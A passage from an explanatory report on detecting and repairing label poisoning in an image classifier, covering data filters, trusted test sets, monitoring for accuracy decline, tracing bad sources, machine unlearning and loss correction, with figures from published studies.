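Where voting by date fails, an operator can still try to remove the poison before training by using a data filter, which gives each training image a suspicion score and flags the images with the highest scores. Filters often find most mislabelled images if the score comes from a model that hasn't learned the wrong labels. They do worse when wrong labels outnumber correct ones among similar images, or when the attacker knows which filter the operator uses. Most filters look for a mismatch between an image and its label, so they can miss designed images with correct labels, such as those of Lu and colleagues. Unlabelled images need other checks, such as Carlini's search for chains of blends.

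### How many images someone has to check

Suppose a training set has 100,000 images and 2% of them are poisoned. A filter catches 90% of the poison and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It flags

0.90 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 98,000 = 1,800 + 4,900 = 6,700 images,

of which only 27% are poisoned. This percentage is the filter's precision, and the 90% is its recall. At ten seconds an image, one person would need almost 19 hours to check them all.

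A filter's precision, the share of flagged images that are actually poisoned, falls sharply when poison is rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a training set of 100,000 images with 0.1% poison, it flags 90 poisoned images and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images are poisoned. If 2% of the training set is poisoned and the filter is improved to wrongly flag only 1% of clean images, it flags 2,780 images, of which 65% are poisoned.

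The operator could also delete all 6,700 images without inspecting them. That lowers the poison share from 2% to 0.2%, but it discards 4,900 good images, which are unlikely to be a random sample.

An operator who only wants a reliable summary figure for the whole dataset can check far fewer images. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) proposes a method that predicts which labels experts will correct and uses those predictions to choose what the experts review next. The method typically estimated the figure to the target precision with substantially fewer checks than competing methods.

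### Disagreement with nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour filter compares each label with the labels of similar images:

1. A network turns every image into a list of features.
2. For each image, the program finds the images with the most similar features, for example the nearest 20.
3. The suspicion score is the fraction of these neighbours with a different label.
4. The program flags the image if the score is above a limit, such as one half.

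If a poodle image is labelled "other" and 18 of its 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "dog", it scores 0.9 and the program flags it.

The filter relies on most of an image's neighbours being correctly labelled. In the earlier example with 100 huskies labelled "dog" and 120 labelled "other", a typical husky has more neighbours labelled "other". The filter would then tend to flag the correctly labelled huskies and keep the poisoned ones, so deleting the flagged images would increase the share of huskies that are mislabelled.

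A related filter compares each image's features with the average for each class and flags the image if it matches another class's average better than its own class's. This is quicker, but "other" images have no common look, so the operator would probably have to divide them into groups and compute an average for each.

### High or late-falling loss

A mislabelled image tends to keep a high loss until the network memorises its label, so the simplest loss filter flags the images with the highest loss after a few epochs of training. *ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of this approach. The operator has to choose a cut-off or know how many labels are wrong, and the filter confuses mislabelled images with correctly labelled ones near the boundary between classes.

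One method condenses the history of the model's predictions for each image into four stages and computes the loss at each. An image counts as clean if its loss falls from every stage to the next and the model gives the same answer for two differently altered copies of it. It counts as borderline if the loss falls steadily but the answers differ, and as mislabelled if the loss doesn't fall steadily.

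A loss filter works much better early in training, before the network has fitted the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned a pretrained network on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, 39% of which were wrong in the sample they checked. They measured each filter by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1. The loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs but only 0.76 after 40, when the network had fitted 99% of the wrong labels.

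Early in training, the network has not yet learned the difficult images. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, the model disagreed with 8.8% of labels after two epochs and with almost none after 40. An early loss filter can therefore flag many unusual but genuine images of dogs, and a late one can miss most of the poisoned images.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, avoid part of this problem by scoring each image with a model that never trained on it. Their method also estimates how many labels are wrong in each direction:

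1. The operator splits the training set into four parts, trains a model on three and scores the fourth. Repeating this for each part gives every image a score from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, the program averages the probability of that class over all images with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. The program counts an image as a real dog if its probability of "dog" reaches the "dog" threshold, and applies the same rule to "other". If an image reaches both thresholds, the higher probability decides. If it reaches neither, the program leaves it out.
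4. The program arranges the counts by label and scales each row up to the number of images with that label.

Suppose 2,000 images have the label "dog" and 8,000 have the label "other", and the thresholds are 0.80 and 0.90. The program might then produce this count matrix:

| | Counted as dogs | Counted as others | All images with this label | Estimated dogs | Estimated others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
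| Labelled "dog" | 1,200 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,920 | 80 |
| Labelled "other" | 250 | 4,750 | 8,000 | 400 | 7,600 |

In the top row, 50 of the 1,250 counted images (4%) look like something other than a dog, and 4% of 2,000 is 80. In the bottom row, 5% look like dogs, and 5% of 8,000 is 400. The estimate is therefore 480 wrong labels, most of them dogs labelled "other".

The matrix also gives the error rates for the label-noise formula. The estimated number of real dogs is 1,920 + 400 = 2,320, so a = 400 / 2,320 = 0.17, and b = 80 / 7,680 = 0.01. An operator who prefers not to delete any images could use these rates to lower the classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.42.

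To clean the data, the operator can remove the 50 and 250 images that the program counted in the wrong class, or remove the estimated 80 and 400, choosing the images for which the probability of the other class most exceeds that of the recorded class.

Using a separate threshold for each class helps when images of one class are mislabelled as another, but not the reverse. If a quarter of all dogs are labelled "other", a good model gives even an obvious dog a probability of only about 0.75 of being a dog. A fixed cut-off of 0.80 would miss every mislabelled dog, but the "dog" threshold falls along with the probabilities, so it can still catch them.

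The method assumes that wrong labels depend only on the true class, so every dog is equally likely to be mislabelled. An attacker can easily violate this assumption. Suppose a training set has 1,000 dogs, 100 of them huskies, and the attacker relabels 80 huskies as "other". An ideal model gives each husky a 0.2 probability of being labelled "dog" and every other dog a probability of 1. The "dog" threshold is then 0.98, so the program counts none of the 80 as dogs, and the matrix shows no errors.

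Results on accidental errors vary widely. In Li, Fan and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, 92 to 94% of the images that confident learning flagged had wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) applied it to 40,000 scanned document pages after reviewers had found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of them. Across eleven models, only 40 to 57% of the flagged pages had wrong labels, and these made up just 11 to 23% of the pages with wrong labels.

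### Influence estimates

An influence estimate measures how much a single training image changes the model. Filters often use self-influence, which is how much training on an image changes the model's loss on that same image. An ordinary image of a dog has little self-influence because the model could learn the same thing from other dog images. An image of a dog labelled "other" has more because few similar images have the same label.

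Retraining the model without each image in turn would take too long, so programs estimate self-influence from the gradient, the list of weight changes that would lower the image's loss. Large changes suggest high self-influence. But the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model memorises the label, so this estimate fails on a finished model for the same reason the loss does. TracIn, a common method, avoids this problem by adding up estimates from copies of the model saved during training.

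Li, Fan and colleagues found a way to look for mislabelled images using only the finished model. They ignore the size of each image's gradient and look at which weights it would change most. Fitting a wrong label shrinks these changes but largely preserves their pattern. The program averages the patterns for each class, then gives an image the label of the closest other class and computes its pattern again. It flags the image if the new pattern fits the new class's average better than the old pattern fit the old class's average.

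The table gives AUCs for finished models trained on CIFAR-10. For the last column, the researchers relabelled 40% of the images in some classes as a similar class, including dogs as "cat" and cats as "dog".

| Filter | What it needs besides the finished model | Human errors, 39% wrong | Swaps between similar classes, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | nothing | 0.757 | 0.809 |
| Self-influence | nothing | 0.747 | not given |
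| TracIn | five saved copies | 0.934 | 0.909 |
| Confident learning | four more training runs | 0.967 | 0.919 |
| Gradient pattern | nothing | 0.965 | 0.992 |

Retraining without the images that the gradient filter flagged improved accuracy in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.6 points on average. Removing the same number of random images changed accuracy by less than two points. In the 11 settings where the researchers compared other filters, average accuracy was 90.2% with the gradient filter, 90.3% with confident learning and 85.8% with filtering by loss.

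The gradient filter still missed 28% of the human errors in the table, so its count of wrong labels was too low. It also did much worse on text, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71 on two tasks with only two classes. The study did not include two-class image tasks or an attacker who chose labels to escape the filter.

### When the poison moves the filter

Most filters learn what is normal from the same training set they check. Steinhardt and colleagues measured how much this matters on the Dogfish dataset. Their filter averages the features of the images in each class to find the class's centre, then removes images too far from the centre of their labelled class. A second rule measures the distance only along the line between the two centres.

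They first gave the filter the true centres, computed without poison. Even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data (23% of the whole set), no attack they tried raised the error above 4%. They also calculated that no attack could raise it above 10%, assuming that the model does about equally well on training and new images and that the filter doesn't discard important clean images.

When the filter instead had to compute the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error from 1% to 22% because the poisoned images had moved the centres. Suppose the training set has 900 clean dog images, and an attacker labels all 540 poisoned images "dog" and places them at the same point, 16 units from the true dog centre. The average shifts towards that point by 540 / 1,440, or 37.5% of the distance. The poisoned images are then only 10 units from the computed centre, so they pass a filter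 that removes everything beyond 10. Moving the centres also turns the line between them, so the second rule measures distance in the wrong direction.

Smaller attacks move the centre much less. With 54 poisoned images, it moves by less than 6% of the distance. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that Dogfish was resilient when the poison was at most 5% of the clean data. An operator can also compute the centres from images with checked labels, so that the attacker can't move them. A few hundred images might be enough for dogs, but "other" would need more because it is so varied.

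Koh and colleagues found that even a small amount of coordinated poison can pass common filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours, training loss and distance from class centres.

### Checking labels with a network that never learned them

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested whether filters fail because of the score they compute or the features they compute it from. It used the label-only backdoor of Jha and colleagues on CIFAR-10, changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels (3%) and none of the images. The attacks made the model classify marked images of trucks as deer, dogs as cats, cars as trucks or cats as dogs.

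For the dog attack, the same nearest-neighbour filter performed very differently depending on which model supplied the features. Its AUC was 0.546, barely better than guessing, with features from the model trained on the poisoned labels. The AUC was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, which never saw the labels, and 0.995 with features from a network of the same design as the poisoned model but trained on clean labels. Ordinary training therefore produces good features for this filter, but fitting the wrong labels makes them much less useful.

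Dey and Islam then deleted the flagged images and retrained the model. The table shows the results for the dog attack. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommended, searches the poisoned model's features for unusual groups of images. The other three filters used DINOv2.

| Filter | Images deleted | Accuracy on unmarked images | Marked dogs classified as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
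| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Confident learning | 2,728 | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2,728 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The best filter removed most of the dog backdoor but not all of it, compared with a model trained on clean labels, which classified 6.1% of marked dogs as cats. The same filter cut the truck attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. To catch 90% of the changed labels in the dog attack, the loss filter would have to delete 29,393 clean images, compared with 2,082 for the filter based on class averages.

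The difference between dogs and trucks probably arises because the attacker can relabel more dogs than trucks unnoticed. Of the 5,000 dogs in the training set, 265 resembled cats so closely that at least half of their nearest neighbours had the label "cat". No truck resembled deer this closely. In a dog-versus-other classifier, an attacker could similarly relabel dogs that look like the foxes, wolves or cats in "other" without being noticed.

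A filter's AUC did not reliably predict how safe the retrained model would be. On the dog attack, confident learning had a higher AUC than class averages (0.959 against 0.951) but left more than twice as much of the backdoor in the retrained model. AUC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, but the operator deletes only the top few thousand, and confident learning ranked fewer of the images with changed labels that high.

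The class-average filter was also the easiest to evade. When attackers knew the filter and chose labels to evade it, it found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the nearest-neighbour filter found 58.5% of them. Switching filters did not protect the model, though. In a test where each filter deleted 5% of the data, one caught 45% of the changed labels and the other 28%, but after retraining the attack's success rate differed by only about two percentage points.

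Dey and Islam recommend checking labels with features from a model that was not trained on those labels, and judging a filter by how well the retrained model performs instead of by the filter's detection score. Computing the DINOv2 features took only 8% as long as one training run, and an operator can reuse them for later checks.

The study's evidence is limited to one dataset of small images, one network design, one backdoor mark that worked and one proportion of poisoned images. The researchers also point out that DINOv2 had probably learned from similar images. This matters less for an operator with ordinary dog photos than for one with medical scans. The study tested only a backdoor attack, so it doesn't show how much overall accuracy these filters would preserve under an indiscriminate attack.

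### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can check a label without comparing it with the rest of the training set, so poison in that set can't influence the result. CLIP, for example, converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this to find labels that don't match the object in the picture. For a dog classifier, the program would flag an image labelled "other" if the image matched the words "a photo of a dog" better than a range of alternatives. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reports that a detector built on CLIP beat competing methods on three collections of medical images in which 10 to 50% of the labels were wrong.

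Newer models can answer questions about an image. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check labels from ImageNet, and counted a label as wrong only if both models classified it as wrong. Human annotators had already relabelled the images.

| Images judged | Labels really wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 292 chosen at random | 11% | 68% | 47% |
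| 486 that other classifiers got wrong | 50% | 86% | 68% |

The judges did worse on ImageNet-A, a collection of photos chosen because they are hard to classify. They found only one of the wrong labels in a sample where a human annotator had found about 14. They would probably do better at checking whether a picture contains a dog, though Guo did not test this. Checking for a dog is much simpler than checking labels from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are easy to confuse.

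Given these figures, such models seem better suited to adding suspect images to the review queue than to clearing images that another filter has flagged. If a model with 68% recall were used to clear images in the review example, it would return about 580 of the 1,800 detected poisoned images to the training set.

People also make mistakes on difficult pictures. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators rechecked nearly 3,000 difficult ImageNet pictures, choosing among labels from people and models without knowing the source of each. In about half of the cases, they accepted the answer from GPT-4o, an older model, as the only correct label or as one of several. An operator can therefore learn from showing reviewers the model's answer alongside the recorded label without saying which is which.

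### Rare dogs and honest mistakes

A filter that looks for unusual images also flags some that are correctly labelled. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Among those with a clear answer, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, and 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised. Deleting all 1,892 images would have removed these difficult images along with the mislabelled ones, and would have caught only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

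Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of dogs, 30 of them showing hairless breeds, and the operator deletes the 5% of "dog" images with the highest loss. If 24 of these 50 images show hairless dogs, the classifier has six left to learn from. Even if it misses every hairless dog, overall dog recall falls by at most three percentage points on a test set with the same mix. In the next retraining round, new pictures of hairless dogs have even higher loss, so the filter removes more of them.

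This kind of loss doesn't show up in the average accuracy figures in the filter studies. An operator can look for it by counting how many images the filter removes from each breed, and by having a person check flagged images before they are deleted. That person can also correct wrong labels, which turns poisoned images into useful examples. Some training methods, covered in a later section, keep suspicious images but limit their effect.

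Honest labelling mistakes can also hide deliberate ones. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from more than one class. A dog-versus-other training set should have fewer errors, since mistaking one breed for another doesn't matter, but a photo of a dog asleep on a sofa can still end up in either folder.

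Suppose that 3% of the clean images in the review example have accidental errors, and the filter catches 90% of those too. It now flags about 9,200 images, and reviewers find 4,446 wrong labels among them, of which 1,800 are deliberate. Correcting an accidental error helps the model as much as correcting a deliberate one. But the operator can't tell from a picture of a dog labelled "other" whether the labeller was careless or hostile, and a few thousand wrong labels may look like ordinary carelessness. The account, website or labeller behind each image is a better clue, because accidental errors are usually spread over many sources, while an attacker may have only a few.

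## How can a fall in accuracy be noticed, traced to poisoning and repaired?

Poison that gets past a data filter can still show up in the classifier's mistakes, but only if the operator tests the classifier on unpoisoned data. A test set drawn from the same incoming images contains the same wrong labels, so a poisoned model can score higher on it than a clean one.

In the running example, suppose an attacker has added 4,500 mislabelled dogs to the training set, and the test set has the same mixture: 500 dogs labelled "dog", 500 other images and 450 dogs labelled "other". The poisoned classifier matches 67.8% of the test labels and the clean one 66.4%, even though the poisoned classifier misses 23% of dogs and the clean one only 7%.

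Scores this low would at least worry the operator, who gets no such warning if only one breed is mislabelled. If huskies are 1% of the test images and four in five of those are mislabelled "other", a model that classifies every husky as "other" scores 0.6 percentage points higher than one that recognises them all.

### Building a trusted test set

A trusted test set should contain the kind of images the classifier receives in use. The operator can draw a random sample of recent user photos and have two staff members label each one without seeing the stored label, while a third settles disagreements. An attacker may have uploaded some of the photos but can't choose the labels staff give them, and a limit per account stops one person from supplying many photos.

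If a fifth of users' photos show dogs, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 200 dog photos. The operator can add more dog photos to the sample and then weight the results so that dogs still count for a fifth of the overall accuracy.

The test images and near-copies of them have to stay out of the training set. The operator should also let few people see the test images, because an attacker who knows which dogs they show can mislabel training images of other dogs.

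To protect the labels, the operator can use a method that *Poisoned Acoustics* proposes for training data. A program hashes each item together with its label, then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. Changing any label changes this final hash, so the operator can store it elsewhere and compare it with a newly computed one before each test.

It also helps to keep part of the test set fixed, to see whether the model has changed, and to add newly checked photos in each round, to see whether users have started sending different pictures.

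### What overall accuracy hides

In the running example, the first 2,500 mislabelled dogs lower balanced accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. A score p measured on n images has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a 93.3% score on 1,000 images is 0.8 points, so the operator can't distinguish the fall from chance. The test would need more than 20,000 images for the fall to equal three standard errors. But dog recall falls by 3.5 points, and with 500 dogs in the test its standard error is 1.1 points. The operator can therefore detect the damage with the same 1,000 images by scoring the dogs separately.

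An attack on one breed can have little or no visible effect on overall accuracy. If the classifier's answers change only for images of that breed, accuracy can't fall by more than those images' share of the test set. If 2% of test images show huskies, misclassifying every husky lowers accuracy by at most 2 percentage points.

*Poisoned Acoustics* states that missing every truck would lower its vehicle classifier's accuracy by at most 2.7 points, because trucks were 2.7% of the recordings. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars made the classifier miss nearly all trucks but left its accuracy unchanged. Either the poisoned model improved on other vehicles or the clean model had already recognised few trucks. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a model that always predicted "car" would have been almost as accurate as the clean one.

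The experiment is also small. The training set had only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips mislabelled a quarter of them. The paper also reports a test with 192 flipped truck labels, more than the number of trucks in the training set. The bound doesn't depend on these results.

The paper recommends an alert for each class after every training run. For dogs, this means counting missed images by breed, which takes a lot of test images. Suppose the operator tracks 100 breeds with 30 test images each, and the classifier normally misses 6.7% of the images of every breed. With so many breeds, an alarm set at seven misses for any one breed would go off by chance after about 26% of training runs. An alarm set at eight would do so after 6% of runs and would still almost certainly catch a breed whose recall had dropped to 50%. Neither alarm would catch a backdoor, since none of the test images contains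 the mark that triggers it.

### Watching from one round to the next

Testing the old and new models on the same images removes much of the chance variation from the comparison. In the running example, the test set has 500 dogs. The model trained with 2,500 mislabelled dogs gets about 18 of them wrong that the clean model got right, and none right that the clean model got wrong. It also corrects about 12 of the clean model's false alarms, so total errors rise by only five or six. Chance could easily explain that small rise, but it could not easily explain why all the changes among the test dogs were for the worse.

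Real models also change some answers at random when they are retrained. Suppose the new model misclassifies 25 dog images that the old model got right, and correctly classifies seven that the old model got wrong. The operator can divide the difference between these counts by the square root of their total, 18 / √32 = 3.2. A result above 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The operator can make a similar comparison on live photos without labelling them. Here the new model changes 3% of all answers from "dog" to "other" and none from "other" to "dog". The operator can then look at the photos whose answers changed, since the change alone doesn't prove that the new answers are wrong.

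A slow decline is harder to notice, because each model is almost as good as the one before it. A running-sum test adds up small losses relative to a fixed starting point:

new sum = max(0, old sum + (dogs missed − usual misses) / standard error − 0.5).

The 0.5 stops chance variation from building up, and the operator investigates when the sum passes 5. The table applies this to the earlier case, in which each round adds 1,000 clean dog images, 1,000 other clean images and 500 mislabelled dog images. It assumes the operator tests each model on 500 newly checked dog images and every score equals its expected value.

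| Round | Dogs missed | Standard errors above usual | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 8.5% | 1.6 | 5.7 |

The running-sum alarm goes off in round 9, although every round's score was less than two standard errors above usual. An alarm triggered by a single score three standard errors above usual would have had only about a 31% chance of going off by then. The running sum is less useful against a sudden collapse in accuracy, which a single test reveals immediately.

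The test relies on a clean starting point. If the first model had already learned from poisoned data, its misses would look normal. An operator who updates the starting point every round would also fail to notice the decline, since dog recall never falls by more than 0.4 points from one round to the next.

### Is it poisoning?

A drop in accuracy can also come from a software fault or a change in what users photograph. Four checks, in this order, narrow down the cause:

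1. Run the old model on the fixed test images again. Neither has changed, so a lower score points to a fault in the software that loads or resizes images, or to altered test labels.
2. Run the old model on newly checked photos. If it does well on the fixed images but badly on these, the inputs have changed, perhaps because users have started photographing dogs in the snow.
3. Retrain on the old training data with the current software. If the result is worse than the old model, the fault is in the training program or its settings.
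4. If the old model passes these checks and only the model trained on the new data does worse, the new data are the likely cause.

The new data may still be bad by accident. For example, a program might shift every label in a file down by one row. If a fifth of the images show dogs and the images are in random order, about 80% of the dog images end up labelled "other" and about 20% of the other images end up labelled "dog". An attacker who wants the classifier to miss dogs would mislabel only the dog images.

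Looking at which dogs were mislabelled can help separate attackers from careless labellers. Careless people tend to miss small or half-hidden dogs, so a batch of large, obvious dogs labelled "other" is more suspicious, as is a batch of mislabelled dogs of a single breed. The direction of the errors doesn't separate the two groups, because both mostly label dogs as "other".

The operator should also compare suppliers' error rates. If honest labellers miss 2% of dogs, one who labels 200 dogs should miss about four. The chance that an honest labeller would miss 20 is less than one in a million. A labeller who misses that many could be lazy instead of hostile, but the operator has to remove or correct the labels either way.

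### Finding the source

An operator who knows where each image came from can retrain the classifier with one source left out at a time and see which removal restores dog recall. This works well if only one source is bad, but the results can be misleading if several are.

Suppose seven accounts have each added 700 mislabelled dog images to the running example, 4,900 in total. Balanced accuracy is 78.8%, and removing any one account's images raises it to 89.8%. Each account therefore seems responsible for 11 points of the loss, but removing all seven accounts' images recovers only 14.5 points. If ten accounts have each added 1,000 such images, the classifier never predicts "dog", and removing one account's images changes nothing because those from the other nine still outnumber the correctly labelled ones.

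Starting from trusted data and adding one source at a time has the opposite weakness. Adding one of these ten accounts would lower balanced accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, but adding five together would lower it to 50%. The operator should therefore test sources in groups as well as one at a time.

Checking labels directly usually takes less work than retraining. If one in ten of a source's "other" images shows a dog, a random sample of 50 of those images has a 99.5% chance of including at least one mislabelled dog.

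When the source records are missing, the operator may be able to work backwards from a particular mistake. The method in *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) starts from a successful attack and repeatedly groups the training data, discarding groups that don't seem to have contributed to the attack. Shan and colleagues report that over 98.4% of the images it flagged were poisoned, and that it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned images. It also withstood four countermeasures. But it needs a particular attack to start from, such as a husky image that the model wrongly rejects, and a general loss of accuracy may not provide a clear one.

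In federated learning, the operator never sees the training images, so it has to trace the poison to a device rather than to individual images. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) propose what they describe as the first method for doing this. They found that defences applied during training often had limited success when many devices were malicious or when data differed greatly between devices.

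### Going back to an earlier model

The quickest repair is to restore an earlier model, if the operator has kept one. The model from just before the alarm may already be damaged. In the running-sum example, the round 8 model misses 8.4% of dogs, compared with 6.7% before the attack. The sum was last at zero in round 1, which suggests the decline began around then, so the operator should go back to the original model.

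That model lacks nine rounds of clean images, so the operator will want to replace it. The next steps are to stop accepting data from the suspected source, remove what it has already supplied and retrain from scratch. The operator also has to remove any pseudo-labels the damaged model assigned.

The operator should then test the new model on the trusted test set at the same threshold as before. If dog recall doesn't return to its earlier level, some of the poison is probably still in the training data. If the operator can't identify a source, the safest training set is the data from before the decline plus any newer images that people have checked.

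### Can a model forget the poison?

Retraining a large network can take a lot of time and computing power. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this by altering a trained model so that it behaves as if certain images had never been in the training set. It is of little use to an operator who trains only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, since retraining that layer is quick.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned images and up to 10% of the original training time. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 after some of these methods were used to undo poisoning meant to lower its overall accuracy.

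| | 1.5% poison | 2% poison | 2.5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Retrain the last three layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Continue training the last three layers on clean images | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Continue training all layers on clean images | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Retrain everything without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

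SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on clean images and differ from them on poisoned ones. Continuing to train on the clean images worked better, recovering 80 to 87% of the lost accuracy. Changing only the last three layers made the model worse, probably because the poison had also damaged the features in earlier layers. Another method, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned images, reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

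The study's results for indiscriminate poisoning are therefore less bleak than its title suggests. The attack was also unusually strong, because the researchers set no limit on changes to the pixels. They found targeted poisoning much harder to remove. Continued training kept accuracy high but typically left the planted errors in place.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Removing poison requires a larger change to the weights than removing ordinary images does, and that change is nearly at right angles to the change produced by training on clean images. This could explain why continued training restores general accuracy more easily than it removes a targeted error. If a model misclassifies one particular husky but gets every clean training image right, further training on those images does almost nothing to correct the error.

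Mislabelled images can also affect a model after its accuracy has recovered. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and deer, and gave the unlearning methods a complete list of the wrong labels. With 2,500 wrong labels, several methods restored test accuracy, but the model still gave most of the mislabelled images their wrong labels. One of those methods gave the best overall result with 5,000 wrong labels. Some methods that removed the swapped labels failed to remove a backdoor, so an operator can't rely on a method just because it worked on a different attack.

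Few operators will have a complete list of the poisoned images. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, even removing 80% of the manipulated images and retraining did not undo the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the new model learns a backdoor from the poisoned images that remain. Their method instead weakens the parts of the old network that respond most to the known poisoned images. On average it lowered accuracy by 1.4%, compared with 5.7% for the method it builds on. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get worse rapidly once less than 80% of the bad data is known.

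The remaining poison does more harm if it has a pattern. A missed image with a random wrong label mostly affects the model's answer for that image, but a few missed backdoor images are enough to teach the model the backdoor again. Dogs labelled "other" probably fall in between, since they all look like dogs but have no single mark in common.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair method for cases where only some of the poisoned images are known. The method adds spare neurons to the network, trains it so that the effect of the known poison, and ideally of similar unknown poison, ends up in those neurons, and then deletes them. The researchers corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in three ways and identified between 10 and 100% of them to the method. On average, the repaired model gave 81% of the corrupted images their true label, compared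 with 54% for a model retrained without the known ones. Both models had an accuracy of about 90.5% on clean test images.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair for operators who no longer have the training data. They briefly train the model on a small set of new images with the suspected type of wrong label, record how the weights change, and move the original weights in the opposite direction. The researchers compared this with brief training on correctly labelled images, using at most 1,000 of them for CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy after patterned errors had affected 40% of the images in some classes.

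| | Pretrained CLIP | ResNet-18 trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 83.1% | 74.5% |
| Move the weights away from the errors | 95.5% | 79.8% |
| Train briefly on clean images | 96.4% | 80.0% |
| Model trained without the wrong labels | 98.4% | 88.7% |

Both repairs worked much better on the pretrained network. On a million clothing photos with real labelling errors, brief training on 1,000 checked images raised accuracy from 66.4% to 71.6%, while moving the weights raised it to 69.3%. An operator who can get a thousand checked images should therefore probably train the network on them, keeping them separate from the trusted test set, unless the network has a backdoor. Brief training on clean images left the backdoor working on every marked image. Mozafari and colleagues almost eliminated it by moving the weights, but they had to know what the mark looked like.

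## Can a classifier be trained to withstand poison that is still in the data?

An operator who can't find every poisoned image can still limit the harm the remaining ones do by choosing a suitable training method, such as early stopping or loss correction. Loss correction assumes that labels are wrong at random. It recovers much of the lost accuracy when they are, but an attacker can easily violate that assumption. Certified defences assume only a limit on the number of poisoned images or labels, and they guarantee that no attack within that limit can change the classifier's answer. On standard image sets with ten classes, the limit for a typical test image has been around 1% of the training set or less, and the classifier usually loses some accuracy on clean data.

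### Correcting the loss

Loss correction uses the two rates from the label-noise formula, a (the fraction of dogs labelled "other") and b (the fraction of other images labelled "dog"). The training program uses these rates to convert the model's probability that an image shows a dog into a probability that its recorded label is "dog", then computes the loss from the converted probability.

Suppose a is 0.25, b is 0, and the model gives a photo a 0.90 probability of showing a dog. The predicted probability of a recorded "dog" label is then 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, which leaves 0.325 for "other". If the label is "other", the loss is 1.12 instead of the usual 2.30, because the calculation includes the chance that somebody mislabelled a dog.

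If a quarter of a group of look-alike dogs are labelled "other", ordinary training settles at a probability of 0.75 for "dog". Corrected training settles at 1, because 0.75 × 1 matches the fraction of the group labelled "dog". If 60% of all dogs were mislabelled, ordinary training would settle at 0.40 and the classifier would classify them as "other", but corrected training would still settle at 1. For an ideal classifier, the correction gives the same classifications as ordinary training with the threshold moved to (1 − a + b)/2.

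The operator needs to know a and b. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues estimate them from a small trusted set of images with checked labels. They train an ordinary model on the untrusted labels, run it on the trusted dogs and set a to the average probability it gives to "other". They then train a new model with the corrected loss on the untrusted images and the ordinary loss on the trusted ones.

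The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 when all the mislabelled images in a class had the same wrong label. Each figure is the error averaged over tests in which 0 to 100% of the untrusted labels were wrong.

| Trusted share of the training set | Trusted images only | All images, no correction | All images, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 31.3% | 53.2% | 6.2% |
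| 25% | 17.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |

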